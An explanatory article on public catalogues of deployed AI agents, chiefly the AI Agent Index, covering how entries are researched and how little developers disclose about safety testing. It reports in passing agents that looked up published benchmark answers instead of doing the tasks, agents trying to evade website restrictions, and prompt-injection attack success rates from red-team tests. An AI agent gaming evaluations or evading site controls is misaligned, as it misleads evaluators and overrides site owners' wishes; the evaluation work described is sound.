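# Catalogues of deployed AI agents and what they record about safety

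## What is a catalogue of AI agents?

A catalogue of AI agents is a public record that lists, for each agent, who makes it, which model it runs on, what it can do without asking a person, and what its developer has published about safety. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools with limited human involvement. Most agents combine a foundation model (a large, general-purpose AI model such as GPT, Claude or Gemini) with software around it. For example, ChatGPT Agent operates websites for its user, Claude Code edits files and runs commands on a computer, and Microsoft's Copilot Studio lets a business build agents for its own office work. The main academic catalogue, the AI Agent Index, covers 67 systems in its 2024 edition and 30 in its 2025 edition.

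### How a model becomes an agent

A foundation model on its own takes in text, and often images, and produces text. It cannot open a file or pay a bill. The software that lets it do such things is called scaffolding, or a harness. *Agent Harness Design* (2026), a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, lists the parts of a harness as the loop, tools, context management and guardrails. A tool is a program or service the model can use through the harness, such as a web browser, a calendar or an expense system. A guardrail is a technical measure meant to prevent harmful actions, such as a permission limit or an input filter.

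For an everyday case, Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) imagines an employee who asks an agent to file the receipts from a business trip. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains the machinery underneath, using OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Put together, the two accounts give roughly this sequence:

1. The employee types the request and attaches photos of the receipts. The software assembles a prompt from the request, some standing instructions, a list of available tools and a description of what the agent may do.
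2. The model processes the prompt. Its output is either a message to the employee or a request to use a tool. Here it produces a plan (transcribe each photo, pull out the amount and vendor, categorise the expense, submit it) and then a request to submit the first item.
3. The software carries out that request in the company's expense system. It adds the result to the prompt and runs the model again on the longer text.
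4. The expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The prompt now contains the rejection, but nothing in it gives the cap. The model's next output may therefore be a question: should the agent fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive?
5. The employee agrees, the software fetches the policy and adds it to the prompt, and the cycle repeats until the model puts out a closing message in place of another tool request.

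Memory in this arrangement is largely the prompt, which carries earlier messages and tool results into each new turn. Every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can process at once, and Bolin points out that an agent could exhaust it by making hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. Codex therefore replaces the conversation with a shorter version once it passes a set length. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) describes other agents that also keep information in storage outside the model.

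### Why an agent needs its own record

When a chatbot contributes to harm, a person usually has to act on its output, for example by running malicious code it wrote. An agent can act without that person, and Casper and colleagues give the example of one that hacks a website by itself. An agent's more ordinary mistakes can also take effect directly. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports that some agents paid with the wrong credit card in simulated airline bookings. In a chat window, the same error would have been a wrong sentence that the reader could ignore.

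The second reason is that the model accounts for only part of what an agent does. Kapoor and colleagues tested the same models in different scaffolding on CORE-Bench Hard, which measures whether an agent can reproduce the computations behind published research. Scaffolding built for the task beat a general-purpose version in 9 of 12 comparisons. The project's website, Princeton University's *HAL*, later reported that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better on the test inside Claude Code than inside the team's earlier scaffolding. It scored 77.8% under automatic grading and 95.5% after people corrected the grading, and the team then declared the test solved. These scores measure ability, not safety, but anyone who had judged the model by its first score would have badly underestimated what a customer could do with it.

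Permissions and setting also affect an agent's risk. Users of Anthropic's apps can always allow an action, require approval for it, or block it, so one person's agent may read a calendar freely while another's has to ask. In Codex, the sandbox (a restricted area that limits which files and networks a program can reach) covers only the command-line tool that Codex provides. Users can add other tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI systems to tools and data, but Bolin says those tools must enforce their own guardrails. Adding one can therefore change the risk even if the model and the rest of the software stay the same. Anthropic says that an agent on a laptop inside a company network can reach different data from the same agent on a personal phone, and that more is at stake if it goes wrong. An open environment also gives outsiders more places to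 plant a prompt injection, a malicious instruction hidden in an email or web page that the agent processes.

Documents about models are still useful. Anthropic observes that a single new model generation can change what agents are able to do, and a flaw in a widely used model reaches every product built on it. But Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) warn in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* that regulators and buyers may draw false assurance from a model's document when it has to stand in for the agent's. Leon Staufer, the lead author, explains in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that behaviour that matters for safety emerges from an agent's planning, tools, memory and policies, not just from the underlying model.

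If an agent's risk depends on what each customer connects it to and permits it to do, a catalogue entry can describe the product but can hardly cover the thousands of ways people set it up. For platforms on which customers build their own agents, Staufer and colleagues recorded the most capable version that a customer could readily configure. This is a sensible convention, though a cautious customer's agent may be quite different.

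### How the AI Agent Index began

When Casper and colleagues began collecting material in August 2024, researchers already had standard forms for describing datasets (datasheets) and models (model cards). They also had public databases such as the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they disclose, and the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of AI systems causing harm. Nobody had a comparable structure for recording an agent's components, intended uses and safeguards. Iyer (2025), in *Researchers Develop an AI Agent Index to Inform Governance of Agentic Systems*, an outside account for Tech Policy Press, also knew of no equivalent.

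The group set out to answer five questions:

- Which organisations develop agents?
- In which fields do people use them?
- What infrastructure do they need?
- How do developers evaluate their performance and safety?
- Which guardrails reduce the risks?

Casper and colleagues call their catalogue the first public database of deployed agents. That is slightly too strong if taken literally, because they found some candidates through AIAgentsList.com, a directory that already listed agents. Their catalogue was new in using a fixed set of 33 fields for every system, including safety testing, outside audits and shutdown procedures. Neither this edition nor its successor adopts a definition of "agent", a word that several disciplines have argued over for decades. Both instead use inclusion criteria, the tests that a system must pass to be entered.

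The catalogue was intended for five audiences. Users would better understand the capabilities and limits of the systems they deal with, and developers would get a detailed picture of what others had deployed. Auditors could use the entries to decide what to test. Policymakers would have evidence for designing rules, and the general public would understand agents better. These audiences do not all need the same catalogue. A policymaker can learn a good deal from a well-chosen sample, but a user mostly wants to look up one product and gains little if it is missing.

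The index publishes no scorecards, partly out of concern that developers would game it by disclosing information selectively and perfunctorily.

The first edition covers the field as of 31 December 2024. The second, by Staufer and colleagues, has a cut-off of 31 December 2025, and the University of Cambridge announced it on 20 February 2026. Interest in agents had grown a great deal in between. Staufer and colleagues cite a mid-2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which 62% of 1,993 companies said they were at least experimenting with agents, though they caution that such figures are prone to hype and conflicts of interest. The new edition covers fewer than half as many systems but records 45 fields for each, giving 1,350 pieces of information in total, compared with more than 2,200 in the first. Its first question is now about who develops the *most impactful* agents, and its third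 is now about the processes and resources that go into building them.

Staufer and colleagues defend the narrower scope by arguing that the most widely deployed agents are likely to have the greatest effect, though they concede that smaller or newer ones may follow other patterns. The narrower scope makes the index harder to compare with the first edition. The team also kept only nine fields unchanged from that edition, according to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*. Some broad tendencies appear in both editions, but a difference in a percentage may reflect the change of systems and fields as much as any change in what developers do.

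### Who supplies the facts, and who checks them

Several other kinds of record cover agents or the companies that make them, and they can look similar on a web page. They differ in where the information comes from and whether anyone other than its source examines it.

| Kind of record | Who supplies the facts | Who checks them | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research index | Researchers, mainly from developers' public documents | Fellow researchers; developers may send corrections | AI Agent Index |
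| Transparency score | Developers, through what they disclose | Researchers, who award points for defined items | Foundation Model Transparency Index |
| Commercial directory | On many sites, the vendors | The site's operator, to varying degrees | AIAgentsList.com |
| Benchmark leaderboard | Testers, from their own runs | Anyone who reruns the tests or reads the logs | Holistic Agent Leaderboard |
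| Incident database | Journalists, researchers and members of the public | Editors or investigators | AI Incident Database |
| Government register | Developers, or public bodies that use AI | The authority in charge, to varying degrees | Official lists of AI systems in public use |
| Machine-readable file | The agent's developer or operator | Often nobody; software can check the format | Agent card |

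The agent card in the last row is a file that gives other software an agent's identity, skills and connection details. Casper and colleagues also call each entry in their Index an "agent card", but researchers write those entries for human readers.

Commercial directories list far more agents than other catalogues. Staufer and colleagues put AIAgentsList.com at over 600 systems and products, twenty times the size of their own catalogue, and they checked their list of candidates against it. Directories are useful for finding agents, but they are weak evidence about safety because many of them exist to connect sellers with buyers. AI Agent Store orders its listings by how much each vendor bids. In *Want to get in front of 3500 B2B AI buyers a week*, SaaStr invites vendors to submit their agents for free to a directory that its staff curate and its users vote on. AIAgentsList.com may well work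 differently, but a long list with ratings doesn't show that anyone has examined the products.

Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, by contrast, reports how well agents perform in its own tests instead of relying on developers' claims. Kapoor and colleagues carried out 21,730 test runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, covering coding, web navigation, science and customer service, for about $40,000. They also used a language model to search the logs for behaviour that scores don't show. On one benchmark of web tasks, they found eight cases in which an agent had found the published answers online instead of working them out. The logs also showed that one piece of scaffolding contained examples from the test it was being used for, so the team discarded its results.

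Kapoor and colleagues note that web benchmarks give a zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's credit card details while attempting the task, so scores alone don't show which failure is more serious.

This kind of testing has limits because most of the scaffolding on the leaderboard comes from research projects rather than commercial products, and the runs don't show a company's safety policy or whom to contact when something goes wrong. Keeping the leaderboard current also takes substantial resources. The count has since risen to 26,597 runs, but Princeton University has paused adding new models so it can work on measuring reliability, and the top results on its site come from models released in 2025. For the Index, by contrast, Staufer and colleagues opened accounts and tried demos where they could, but ran no experiments on how the agents behave. An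 entry can therefore report that a developer describes a sandbox without establishing whether the sandbox works.

Incident records start from events after release. The research organisation Transluce publishes notable cases of agent activity on the public internet in its *Incident Investigations*. An October 2026 post describes agents that tried to get past website restrictions during benchmark runs. The investigators identified the models involved but did not establish that any attempt succeeded. A second post from the same day describes what may be agents searching historical newspapers across five archives. The investigators could not identify the model or the operator in that case, so the report cannot be linked to a catalogue entry.

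## How is an entry researched and checked?

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is the easiest product to follow through the 2025 Index, because Staufer and colleagues print its whole entry in their paper. They chose it, without contacting Anthropic, because it is so well documented that none of its fields is marked "None" or "None found". Most other entries have gaps, and the Index's results depend heavily on how the researchers handled them.

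### Finding the candidates

The team first asked ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5, each in a mode that searches the web at length, for the most significant agents available, specifying that these should be "actually agentic, not just AI chatbots". It also asked ChatGPT about coding agents that can do general-purpose work and, separately, about what was missing from the list so far. The searches produced 95 candidates. For the 2024 edition, Casper and colleagues had used web searches, academic literature, benchmark leaderboards and existing lists of agents.

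A model asked for "significant" agents will probably return the ones that people already write about. The searches used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which also make 10 of the 30 agents listed on the AI Agent Index's home page. Those companies would have products on almost anyone's list, so the overlap isn't evidence of bias, but it is a good reason to consult other sources. Staufer and colleagues compared their candidates with the index's 2024 edition, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and AIAgentsList.com, and asked two experts on the Chinese market to look for anything they had missed.

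The team then applied the inclusion criteria, which concern how agentic, prominent and available a product is. Claude Code met the prominence criterion with 348,625 searches in its peak month, against a minimum of 10,000. In ambiguous cases, the team researched the full entry for a product before deciding whether to include it. This takes longer, but it avoids excluding a product just because its marketing is vague.

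### Filling in the fields

Seven of the nine authors read the sources and wrote a note in each field, averaging 14 words. Of the 45 fields, four hold the evidence for inclusion, such as search volume, and the other 41 describe the product itself. Sixteen of these are new, and 16 are adapted from the 2024 edition. That edition did not record real-world incidents, which now have their own field.

| Group of fields | Number | Examples from the Claude Code entry |
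|---|---|---|
| Inclusion criteria | 4 | 348,625 searches in the peak month; developer valued at $183 billion |
| Product overview | 8 | First release on 24 February 2025; advertised as a coding agent |
| Company and accountability | 8 | Anthropic, PBC, of Delaware; Responsible Scaling Policy as safety framework |
| Technical capabilities | 8 | Runs on any Claude model; works with files, commands and MCP tools |
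| Autonomy and control | 5 | L1 to L4, on a scale from L1 (user directs) to L5 (user only observes) |
| Ecosystem interaction | 4 | Web traffic carries names such as Claude-User; no fixed network addresses |
| Safety, evaluation and impact | 8 | Permission prompts; optional sandbox; bug bounty; one known incident |

Each annotator covered a group of fields for all 30 agents, not a group of agents, so one person judged every sandbox by the same standard. This should make comparisons between products more reliable, but it makes contradictions within an entry easier to miss. In the AI Agent Index's entry for *Browser Use*, a tool that operates websites, a note in one field records that customers can use the product as an MCP server. Yet the field for interoperability standards reads "None found", even though the annotators' instructions for that field cover MCP servers. Another note breaks off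 after "All actions are".

### The rules behind the answers

Annotators could use only public information, including documentation, help pages, company blogs, published papers, demo videos and what they could see in the product's interface. For open-source agents, they read the documentation but not the code. They had to cite a source for every field, and the team archived the web pages so that readers can still check a claim after a company rewrites its site.

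The annotators also ran no experiments, which limited what they could establish. The Claude Code entry records Anthropic's statement that its web crawlers obey robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner tells automated visitors which pages to avoid. It also cites reports of very heavy crawling that in some cases seemed to ignore site owners' preferences. The entry doesn't establish which account is right. For Browser Use, the annotators inferred from a promise to get past "any captcha or anti-bot systems" that the product probably doesn't obey robots.txt. Sending the agent to a test website and reading the visitor log would have provided stronger evidence, but the annotation guide gives this kind of test as an example of what not to do.

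Annotators wrote "None found" when they found no public information and "None" when they confirmed an absence. The Browser Use entry has "None" under user approval because the agent does not ask permission for any type of decision. It has "None found" under third-party testing, so someone may have tested the product privately. The team found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields. In the 2024 edition, Casper and colleagues wrote either "None" or "Unknown" when they had no information, so a "None" from that edition is much weaker evidence of absence than a "None" from 2025.

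The distinction between finding no evidence of something and concluding that it is absent is hard to maintain in practice. When recording whether Browser Use identifies itself to people as an AI, the annotators wrote "None found", which is supposed to mean only that they found no evidence. But they went on to claim that "there is no disclosure", because the traffic looks like a human's.

The rule of recording the most capable version raises the recorded autonomy of platforms on which customers build their own agents. HubSpot's Breeze, a builder for business workflows, requires approval for actions by default, but customers can set up agents that start automatically and run in the background without approval. Staufer and colleagues therefore place deployed Breeze agents at L5. Annotators were supposed to note the default settings too, and a buyer should look for them, since the recorded level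 may describe an agent the buyer would never build.

### Model evidence in an agent's entry

Under the annotation guide, annotators should record the safety features of the agent, not those of its underlying model. Evaluations of a model alone do not count "unless properly contextualized". Yet four of the eight safety fields for Claude Code (risks evaluated, internal safety evaluations, third-party testing and benchmark performance) refer to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models that can run inside Claude Code.

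Part of this document does fit the rule. Anthropic gave Opus 4.5 the standard Claude Code tools and 49 malicious requests, such as help with writing malware, and ran each request ten times. The model refused 77.8% of the time. Anthropic then added extra standing instructions and a reminder, each time the model opens a file, to consider whether the file is malicious. With these safeguards, the refusal rate rose to 97.35%. The success rate on 61 harmless or borderline requests also rose slightly, from 93.07% to 96.52%, so the model was not simply refusing more of everything. Anthropic said it would use both safeguards when Claude Code runs on Opus 4.5.

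This is reasonable evidence about the agent, because the test included the product's tools and safeguards, and the safeguards made a large difference. But the test covers only one danger, a user who asks for something harmful, and doesn't show whether Claude Code's permission prompts or sandbox work. The result also depends on which model the user selects. With the same safeguards, the older Opus 4.1 refused only 84.29% of the malicious requests.

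The entry for third-party testing is harder to defend, because the field's instructions call for testing specific to the agent. The annotators cite a benchmark from Gray Swan, an outside company that tests AI systems by attacking them. Gray Swan measured how often prompt injections and similar attacks succeed against models that use tools, drawing on attacks that had already worked against several models. Anthropic presents these as results for its models, not for Claude Code. They would apply equally to another company's agent running on Opus 4.5, and under the Index's rule that company should get no credit for them.

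A closer match appears elsewhere in the system card. Anthropic tested prompt injections in coding environments using a Gray Swan tool that keeps adapting its attacks. Against Opus 4.5 with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 0.3% of the time, and an attacker allowed 200 attempts succeeded 10% of the time. But Anthropic applied no additional safeguards in this test and does not describe it as a test of Claude Code.

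Staufer and colleagues seem undecided about what counts as third-party testing of an agent. They name Claude, ChatGPT and Codex as the only agents with documented third-party testing. But they also describe Claude Code as the only system with information in all eight safety fields, one of which is third-party testing. Both statements can be true only if that field contains information they did not count as testing of the agent. A label on each result showing whether the test covered the model alone, the model with the agent's tools or the finished product would have removed the doubt.

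### Second review and the GPT-5.2 check

At least one other annotator reviewed each field. The team found discrepancies in 37 of the 1,350 fields (2.7%) and resolved them through discussion. This low rate is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because many fields hold plain facts, such as a company's name or website, on which two people would hardly ever differ. Someone who reviews a finished note is also probably less likely to disagree with it than someone who answers the same question from scratch.

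For comparison, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores developers on 100 items of disclosure. Two team members independently scored each developer on each item, and they disagreed on 138 of the 1,300 scores, or 10.6%. Awarding a point is a different task from writing a note, so the two rates can't be compared as measures of accuracy. The Index's low figure also should not be read as an error rate.

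Staufer and colleagues next used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with web search to look for mistakes. For each field of each agent, the process had three steps:

1. The model received the existing note, the instructions for the field and a list of known sources, and searched for official material about that specific product.
2. A second request turned the findings into a proposed note with links, a confidence rating and a list of any disagreements with the original.
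3. An annotator compared the two notes side by side, checked the sources by hand and changed the published note if necessary.

This is a sensible use of a language model, since a person made every final decision. It probably works best for finding pages that the annotator missed. It is less independent than a fresh search because the model was given the human answer before it started. The team doesn't report how many notes changed as a result, so it is hard to tell how much the check contributed.

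### What developers corrected

On 12 December 2025, the team emailed every company a link to its draft entry and asked for corrections by 11 January 2026. The email explained what "None found" meant, so a company could respond with a link to any published safety test the annotators had overlooked. By publication, 23% had responded in some form, which fits either 7 of the 30 agents or 5 of the 22 companies behind them. The researchers received substantive comments on only 4 agents. The response period included Christmas and New Year, which probably reduced the number of replies.

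For the first edition, in 2024, Casper and colleagues contacted developers as they finished each draft, and 36% responded. Staufer and colleagues attribute the later fall in the response rate to a change in scope, because the first edition included academic groups, which replied more often. That is plausible, so the fall does not show that companies became less cooperative.

The low response matters most for the "None found" fields. For 26 of the 30 agents, no developer gave substantive comments on the draft, which could mean that the entry was right, that the email reached the wrong person or that nobody had time. Wan and colleagues had much more contact with the 13 companies they scored. On average, a company clarified, corrected or updated its disclosures on 18.9 of the 100 items, and its score rose by 9.71 points. Some of that increase probably came from new disclosures rather than corrections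 of the researchers' mistakes, but it suggests that a draft based on public documents can change a good deal once a company engages with it. The companies could also improve their scores by responding, an incentive that the AI Agent Index deliberately doesn't offer.

The team promised to keep the correspondence confidential, so readers cannot see the messages that led to a field being corrected. Readers can submit their own corrections through a form that remains open on the website.

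### Two counts that do not match

Some inconsistencies remained after all these checks. In their discussion of autonomy, Staufer and colleagues count Browser Use among the five browser agents. The website lists it as "Enterprise", and the published totals of 12 chat, 5 browser and 13 enterprise agents are correct only if it is counted that way.

Moving Browser Use to the browser group would have little effect on the main safety comparison. Six of its eight safety fields read "None found", so the browser group's share of empty safety fields would rise from 24 of 40 (60%) to 30 of 48 (63%), while the enterprise share would stay at about 66%. The classification matters more for statements about a handful of agents. For example, the paper names Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet as two of five browser agents that users cannot easily steer during a task, but the website does not classify Browser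 Use as a browser agent.

The paper also gives two totals for system cards about specific agents. Its findings count four, for ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, but a case study counts only two, for ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The Claude Code entry suggests that the totals differ because they count different things. Its source is a section of a model's system card, so Claude Code counts as an agent with a published safety evaluation but not as one with a dedicated card. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* uses the wider description, agents with any published safety evaluation, for the same four.

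On that reading, both totals are defensible, though neither is strictly a count of the 30 entries. Google's entries are Gemini, Gemini CLI and Gemini Enterprise, and none is called Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Anyone citing these totals should say which kind of document they mean.

### How much of the work could AI do?

Staufer and colleagues chose careful human annotation over wide coverage, but they suggest that language models with search could extend the Index to more products. Describing all 600 or so systems on AIAgentsList.com in 41 fields each would take about 24,600 annotations.

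Wan and colleagues tested how well an AI agent can do this kind of research. They built one on Anthropic's Claude 4 and had it look for information about six companies that had not submitted their own reports: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. Team members separately searched the same kinds of sources, and annotators then compared the results on all 100 items.

The agent found more relevant information than the human team on an average of 13 items per company, while the human team found more on an average of 8. The agent did better for five of the six companies and tied for Alibaba, where each found more on 16 items. The human search had taken weeks of work.

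The agent's advantage depended on the type of information. For items about how companies build their models, including training data and computing power, it found extra material on at most one per company and missed material on up to eight. Wan and colleagues think this is because such facts are deep inside a few long documents. For items about how companies distribute models and handle their use, where the facts are scattered across many pages, it found extra material on three to 14 per company.

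Many of the Index's safety fields also rely on scattered information. For example, a company may describe its bug bounty, sandbox settings and penetration tests on different pages of its site. An agent could therefore be especially useful for searching again wherever a person has written "None found". The comparison dates from mid-2025, and newer models would probably search better.

Judging relevance is the harder problem. The human researchers mostly erred by missing things. The agent missed things too, but it also returned material that only looked relevant, and Wan and colleagues often needed deep knowledge of the subject to tell the difference. In a catalogue of agents, a model's system card is this sort of material. An automated process that accepted every such document would fill many empty safety fields with tests of something other than the product, making the market look better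 tested than it is. Until agents can judge relevance reliably, the number of entries a team can publish will depend on how many findings its experts have time to check.

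## What do the catalogues show about safety disclosure?

Both editions of the AI Agent Index show that developers published far more about what their agents do than about safety testing. For the 2024 edition, Casper and colleagues found documentation for 47 of the 67 systems (70%) and public code for 33 (49%). Only 13 systems (19%) had a public safety policy. Developers had published information on internal safety evaluations for five systems (7.5%) and on external evaluations for six (9%).

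Academic projects raised the figure for code considerably. In that edition, 16 of the 18 academic projects released their code, compared with 17 of the 49 company products, or about 35%. Most of the systems with formal, published safety tests came from a few large companies, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so the teams that were most open about their code were mostly not the ones publishing safety tests.

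Safety policies were more than twice as common as evaluations, perhaps because a company can write one policy for all its products but has to test each product separately. Casper and colleagues accept that some developers may have had internal safety documents that outsiders could not find.

### The eight safety fields

In the *2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer and colleagues recorded eight items of safety information about each agent. The results below come from the version they published for a conference in June 2026.

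| Field | What the annotators looked for | Result for the 30 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails | Methods that protect against harmful actions, either built in or left for the customer to add | 9 have none documented |
| Sandboxing | Where the agent runs, such as the user's computer or a virtual machine (a simulated computer), and what separates it from other systems | 9 have a sandbox or virtual machine documented |
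| Risks evaluated | Which dangers the developer assessed | 7 have system cards on catastrophic risks, autonomy and misuse |
| Internal safety evaluations | What the developer tested and found, and whether the test covered the agent or only its model | 25 have no published results |
| Third-party testing | Who outside the company tested the agent itself; general compliance audits do not count | 23 have no information |
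| Benchmark performance | Scores reported by the developer | 9 have scores for coding or computer use |
| Bug bounty | A programme through which outsiders can report security flaws | 18 have one |
| Known incidents | Safety incidents and reported vulnerabilities in 2025 | 8 have at least one |

Of the 240 safety fields, 135 (56%) are empty. Two of the eight types of field don't clearly belong in that total. Coding benchmark scores measure ability rather than safety, and an incident field may be empty because the product has had no incidents.

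Neither problem changes the result much. At most 22 agents can have an empty incident field, and at most 21 can have an empty benchmark field. Removing all 43 of these fields from the count still leaves 92 of the remaining 180 (51%) empty.

The catalogue is much fuller outside the safety group, where only 92 of 1,110 fields (about 8%) are empty, out of 227 empty fields overall. This comparison exaggerates the contrast, because the non-safety fields include the product's name and website, which are never missing. The total of 227 also mixes confirmed absences with unsuccessful searches, because the team's chart of the whole catalogue uses one colour for both "None" and "None found".

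### Safeguards without test results

Developers describe safeguards more often than they publish evidence that the safeguards work. Of the 30 agents, 21 have some kind of documented guardrail and 18 have a bug bounty or another way to report flaws, but only five have any published results from internal safety tests.

Outside testing is similarly rare. Staufer and colleagues found no information about it for 23 agents and count it as documented for three. For the other four, they recorded some information, but not enough to count as documented testing. One of these is probably HubSpot's Breeze, since HubSpot says an outside company tried to break into the product but publishes neither the method nor the results.

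The most autonomous agents do somewhat better. According to the AI Agent Index, 13 agents have "frontier levels of autonomy", and developers have published safety evaluations of the agent itself for four of them. None of the other 17 agents in the catalogue has one. Four out of 13 is still a poor rate for the products that can do the most without a person. The website gives no cut-off for "frontier", so it is hard to say how much the difference depends on where the team drew the line.

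Staufer and colleagues describe the pattern as a weaker form of "safety washing", in which companies publish high-level safety frameworks but disclose only some of the evidence needed to judge the risks. The counts give this some support. Developers refer to a company-wide framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, for fifteen agents, but have published internal results for only five.

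But "washing" also suggests a motive, which the counts can't establish. A small company may have no one who knows how to test an agent, and a larger one may worry that detailed results would help attackers. Many developers publish few test results of any kind. Only nine agents have benchmark scores for coding or computer use, so the claim that developers say more about capabilities than safety rests largely on product descriptions rather than measurements.

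### The figures changed after publication

Early reports about the 2025 edition give different numbers from the conference version. When the University of Cambridge announced the results in February 2026, it reported 198 empty fields in the whole catalogue, compared with 227 in the conference version. It also reported that browser agents had the highest share of empty safety fields, at 64%, followed by enterprise agents at 63% and chat agents at 43%.

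The early version of the paper wrongly ranked browser agents as having the largest share of empty fields, with 67 out of 104. The five browser agents have eight fields each, or 40 in total, and 104 is the total for the 13 enterprise agents, so someone had evidently swapped the two labels. In the conference version, enterprise agents have the largest share of empty fields.

The number of agents with known incidents or reported security concerns also rose from five to eight. The additions were Claude Code, Manus and ServiceNow's agents. Claude Code should have been in the first count, because its entry in the same paper already listed a cyber espionage campaign under incidents.

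These corrections did not change the main finding. The early version had 133 empty safety fields in its chart and 135 in its introduction, and the conference version has 135 in both. But the later figures are better for judging which kind of agent is worst documented. In June 2026, the website that Casper and colleagues started for the Index still listed the 2025 edition as the latest.

### Does the type of agent matter, or the company?

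The corrected figures still vary a good deal by agent type. The last column shows how many agents of each type are from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, the companies that Staufer and colleagues associate with system cards.

| Type | Agents | Empty safety fields | Share empty | From OpenAI, Anthropic or Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | 13 | 69 of 104 | 66% | 2 |
| Browser | 5 | 24 of 40 | 60% | 1 |
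| Chat | 12 | 42 of 96 | 44% | 7 |

Chat agents look better documented, but more than half of them come from these three companies. Documentation varies more within the chat group than between groups. Claude Code's entry has information in all eight safety fields. The entries for Kimi OK Computer, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Manus, from a company incorporated in the Cayman Islands, have it in only one field each. These two products account for 14 of the chat group's 42 empty fields. For a buyer, the developer is probably a better guide to how much safety information is available than the type of product.

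Manus also shows why a count of filled fields is a crude measure. It is one of the eight agents with a known incident or reported security concern, so if only one of its safety fields contains information, that field must be the one for incidents. Its only recorded safety information would then be that something went wrong or that someone found a weakness. A product with no incidents and no other safety information would score zero out of eight, but the lower score would hardly make it worse than Manus.

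The type of product does seem to have some effect of its own on disclosure. Companies that sell tools for building agents tend to leave safety measures to their customers. Seven of the 13 enterprise products come with guardrails that customers can set up, but have no documented sandboxing or other containment. Staufer and colleagues name Zapier, Salesforce and OpenAI's AgentKit as platforms that offer optional guardrails and say little about built-in protection. OpenAI was much more forthcoming about ChatGPT Agent, which it runs itself, and published a detailed system card for it.

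### What Perplexity and HubSpot mean by safety

Perplexity's Comet is a web browser with a built-in agent, which the company advertises for jobs such as ordering groceries and sorting email. HubSpot's Breeze lets a business set up agents that work with its customer records. Both companies publish safety material, but it is mostly about different dangers.

The AI Agent Index's entry for Perplexity's *Comet* lists safeguards against prompt injection by malicious web pages and gives prompt injection as the only risk the company evaluated. Perplexity has also published research on defending browser agents against such attacks, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety results for Comet itself. The entry has "None found" under sandboxing, internal evaluations, third-party testing, benchmarks and safety framework.

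HubSpot is more concerned with what happens to a customer's data. The company's main page on trust in AI, from HubSpot, promises customers that they can see how their data is used, and directs them to pages on privacy, security and compliance. HubSpot's *Breeze Agents* lists three frameworks under security controls:

- the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, which is voluntary
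- a checklist for language models from OWASP, a non-profit organisation that works on software security
- OWASP's list of the ten main security risks in applications built on language models

Customers can't learn what HubSpot tested or how Breeze performed from the names of these frameworks, though they are sensible ones to consult. Staufer and colleagues found that the product limits its agents mainly through tool permissions and user roles. It also uses PurpleLlama, a set of open-source safety tools from Meta, as a protective layer around the model. Staufer and colleagues argue that Breeze has a natural sandbox that limits harm to outsiders, because it works mostly inside a company's own databases and business tools. The sandbox does less to protect the company itself, since its customer records are inside.

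Each approach suits its market. Someone who lets a browser act while logged in to their email has good reason to worry about hostile web pages. A business that hands over its customer list will want to know who can read it and whether the arrangement is legal. But a customer of either company would still struggle to find out how often the agent does something harmful when nobody is attacking it.

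#### What a compliance certificate covers

Much of the published assurance about enterprise agents concerns compliance with general standards. The most familiar is SOC 2, a report in which an independent auditor examines how a service company protects its systems and its customers' data. The auditor may look at who has access to servers, how the company monitors them and what it does after a breach. For a Type I report, the auditor checks whether the company's controls are suitably designed at a given date, and for a Type II report, whether they worked over a period of months.

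A SOC 2 report is useful evidence about the company, but an agent could send a confidential file to the wrong person even if every control in the report worked as intended. The server could be secure, and the agent could be using the permissions of an employee who was allowed to open the file. An ordinary SOC 2 examination doesn't require the auditor to test how the agent responds to a misleading email.

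Such standards are not limited to enterprise products. The Comet entry lists SOC 2, the European data protection law GDPR and the PCI standard for payment cards. The Breeze entry lists SOC 2, GDPR and HIPAA, the American law on health information. Companies have to obey GDPR and HIPAA where they apply, so complying with them does not show unusual care. Because 25 of the 30 agents have at least one documented compliance standard, these standards are a poor way to tell careful developers from careless ones.

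Staufer and colleagues record compliance under the company, outside the Index's eight safety fields, and their instructions for third-party testing exclude general compliance audits. An enterprise developer's certificates therefore add nothing to its agent's safety total. This seems right for a catalogue of agents, because the certificates mostly concern the company. But many corporate buyers would regard a SOC 2 report as their main evidence of safety, and they may be surprised to see the product's safety fields almost empty.

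#### An audit that nobody could see

Four of Comet's eight safety fields are empty (50%), which is slightly better than the 56% for all agents. The University of Cambridge called Comet one of the least transparent agents in the catalogue. That description fits its disclosure of test results better, since the fields for internal evaluations, outside testing and benchmarks are all empty.

Yet Perplexity had hired an outside security firm, Trail of Bits, to examine Comet's AI features before launch, according to the firm's *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026). Trail of Bits carried out the audit in April 2025, about three months before the browser's release on 9 July. It published the account on 20 February 2026, seven weeks after the Index's cut-off and on the same day as the Cambridge announcement.

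An outside company had therefore tested the agent itself, which is what the field for third-party testing is meant to record. "None found" was still the correct entry at the end of 2025, because the public had no way of knowing about the audit. Perplexity's head of security says it helped the company find and close gaps before launch, so it probably made the product safer even while it was secret.

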